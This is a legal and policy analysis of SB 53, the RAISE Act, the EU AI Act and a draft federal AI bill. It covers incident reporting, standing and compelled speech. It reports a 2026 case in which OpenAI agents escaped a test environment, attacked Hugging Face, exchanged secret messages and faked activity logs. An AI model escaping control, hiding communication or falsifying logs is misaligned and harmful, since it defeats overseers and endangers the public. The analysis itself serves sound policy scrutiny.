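The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence cases, a harm can be foreseeable without being probable, as long as a reasonable person would have guarded against it. For "material", a court might look to securities law. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that falsely denied merger talks, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. On that reading, a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people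 could be material, but a one in a billion chance probably would not be.

A court may rarely need to decide this, because the main duties do not depend on a finding that a catastrophic risk exists. A large company that considers its model harmless must still publish a summary of the assessment behind that conclusion. The legislature found only that "there is concern" that advanced AI systems "could" have dangerous capabilities. Legislators are free to rely on the word "could", even though it weakened Hunt's complaint.

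### What companies must publish

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" one also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. Large developers have three further duties:

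- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. It has to cover how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they use outside evaluators, and how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers.
- When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

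SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable risk or let the state block a model. Each company writes its own framework, so a company that makes few commitments has few it can violate. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of late amendments.

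The law does let one group of private plaintiffs sue. An employee whose job is to manage these risks can take her company to court if it punishes her for reporting a danger. She needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Like Kaufmyn, she has to show that her fear was reasonable, but she does not have to show an emergency, and her lost job is an ordinary, concrete injury.

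### An escape that OpenAI did not have to report

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

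The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, showed how narrowly the law applies. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the attack qualified, because it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions and because an incident with little damage is weak evidence of a higher risk of mass death. In August, a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reports. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, which did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

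Later evidence weakens part of the official's conclusion. At the end of August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on the agents' behavior. According to Mission Local, they found secret messages between agents and faked activity logs, which look a good deal like deception. The requirement of a "materially increased" risk would still be hard to meet. Arnold and Llerena object that this requirement is backwards, because governments need reports to learn whether a risk has increased.

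On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under other laws, for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

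If the complaint is accurate, the state learned more from its investigation than from the reporting law. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* raised a similar objection to the cost of precautions, but an attorney general suing in state court does not have to meet *Clapper*'s standing requirement.

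Nobody has yet shown in court that a company broke SB 53. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether any company was following the law.

### New York and the European Union

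An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a stricter test, under which a harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, she signed a final version that replaced much of the text with California's (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and all three states define a critical safety incident in the same way.

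*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules under the act. The office, which has no counterpart in California, may be able to fill some gaps in reporting without waiting for the legislature.

The EU's AI Act (2024) uses the term "systemic risk" for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are so widely used or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and disclose information about them.

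A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply. It names four systemic risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must estimate how probable and severe each risk is, in words or numbers. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and agrees not to go ahead with a model that fails them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company facing a fine could argue that a "reasonably foreseeable" effect must be more than the purely hypothetical risk that the EU court ruled out in *Pfizer*.

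| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations (presumed to pose systemic risk) |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
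| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is the source for the New York penalty figures and also reports that the original bill allowed fines of up to $30 million.

### Why legislators can act when nobody can sue

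The Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to have an injury, but a legislature can pass a law without finding one. When a law does not restrict a fundamental right or single out a protected group, judges ask only whether legislators could rationally have thought it would help. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that legislators may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". SB 53 would easily pass that test. OSHA had to meet a higher standard for benzene because of how the Court read its statute, which Congress could have changed.

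This difference makes sense because voters can remove legislators who guess badly, and a legislature can amend a law every year. A legislature can also spread a modest burden over a whole industry, whereas Hunt asked a judge to impose a severe one on a single company.

Congress can legislate against speculative harms, but it cannot give private plaintiffs standing to sue over them simply by passing a statute. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue over violations, yet the environmental groups in *Lujan* still lost because they had not shown an injury. The Court confirmed in *TransUnion* that a statutory violation does not by itself injure anyone.

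State legislatures can let more people sue in state court, but California has mostly chosen not to. In its 2026 session, the legislature let children sue over companion chatbots only if they suffer "an actual harm" and left enforcement of the other new AI and privacy laws to public officials, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### When a disclosure law compels speech

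A company could make a court examine the evidence for catastrophic risk by challenging SB 53 as compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the state's power to compel speech as well as to censor it, and how much evidence the state needs depends on the kind of speech it compels.

| Kind of rule | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Requires a business to state uncontroversial facts about what it sells | A harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical" (*NIFLA v. Becerra*, 2018) |
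| Burdens speech without targeting its content | Harms that are "real, not merely conjectural", which the rule will reduce (*Turner v. FCC*, 1994) |
| Targets speech because of its content | A compelling need, for which "ambiguous proof will not suffice" (*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, 2011) |

*Turner* concerned a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, which Congress passed because it feared that many stations would otherwise fail. The Supreme Court accepted that legislators have to forecast, but it wanted evidence that the stations were in danger. It upheld the law five to four in 1997, after 18 months of further fact-finding. In *Brown*, by contrast, the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it.

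*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is probably the precedent most threatening to SB 53. A California law required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The Ninth Circuit applied the strictest test and blocked the requirement, even though the reports would have gone only to state officials. SB 53 similarly requires companies to give opinions about a disputed danger.

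California could answer that SB 53 concerns what a company's own product can do, whereas the children's law made businesses judge other people's speech. SB 53 also lets companies choose their own thresholds and publish the conclusion that their models are safe. These differences are substantial. Still, requiring companies to disclose a model's release date or the facts of an incident would be easier to defend than requiring an assessment of catastrophic risk, which a company could call too controversial for the lenient test.

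The state might also argue that the harm is the public's existing ignorance, so it need not prove a future catastrophe. But in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont law on labeling milk from hormone-treated cows because consumers' curiosity was not a strong enough reason. Under that reasoning, California would need to show that the public has something important to learn. The escapes of 2026 help show this for cyberattacks and failures of control, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction.

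No developer appears to have asked a court to strike down SB 53 on these grounds. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but now wants it strengthened. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the June export controls

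State laws such as SB 53 are more vulnerable to Congress, which could override them directly. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through a defense bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). On December 11, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

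In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that it would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. It would also let the federal government block a model, which SB 53 does not, but only under these conditions:

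- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
- It comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department petitions a federal court and proves its case there.

The thresholds match California's, but the word "imminent" replaces "material", which creates the same difficulty that private plaintiffs face. Suppose every expert agreed that a new model had a 5% chance of escaping within three years and killing thousands of people. That risk would be material under almost any definition. A judge might still find that it was not imminent, unless she considered a harm imminent when the last chance to prevent it was about to pass. Under that reading, the risk from a model whose weights anyone can download would be imminent just before release.

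Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that evaluators would not need a license, so they could compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft would at least require them to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies" (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The company promised to rewrite the section on overriding state laws because the wording was "not precise enough". Stanciuc does not report any plan to change the imminence requirement.

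The case for involving a judge is stronger than the critics suggest, because officials can misuse a power to ban products. Anthropic had recently seen how quickly officials can act. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's approach to new models as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

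No judge had to find a catastrophic risk before the models were taken off the market, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary process for challenging agencies in court. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for 19 days without publicly proving anything. Under Anthropic's draft, it might be unable to stop a model even if it could prove the model was dangerous. Congress could avoid both results by letting an agency suspend a model briefly and requiring a judge to approve any longer ban. The judge could apply a test like the one in *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case, which considers the severity of a harm as well as its probability.

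### Evidence before regulation, or regulation to get evidence

SB 53 is a compromise over how much evidence a legislature should have before it acts. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California had called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

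Waiting has advantages. Legislators who do not understand a danger may regulate the wrong thing, and companies and officials then build their work around the mistake. SB 53's computing threshold could become an example, since the legislature found that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks, though a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027. Rules also cost money to follow, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed additions could become a "moat" protecting it from newer competitors, but he thought the protections might also be needed.

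Waiting for evidence before regulating is a problem because AI companies hold most of it. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can therefore delay regulation for reasons largely unrelated to safety, and they compare this with the tobacco industry's long campaign to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. They want the first AI laws to make companies produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law of this kind. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims.

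This second position seems stronger for disclosure than for bans. Suppose reporting costs the industry $100 million a year and reveals, one year earlier, a flaw with a 1% annual chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Fixing it then avoids an expected loss of $200 million, so the law is worthwhile even though the accident will probably never happen. A ban that cost $10 billion a year would need much better evidence. People wary of detailed rules can also accept this reasoning, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than such rules can.

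But the benefit depends on companies looking for flaws and on someone acting when they find one. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report its risk assessments but no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to assess less. They also doubt the value of reports that stay inside a state agency with little authority. Two 2026 California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, partly address this criticism by creating a state-recognized system for auditing AI.

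Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary will omit the Hugging Face attack, the best-known loss of control so far, unless the state changes its reading of that attack.
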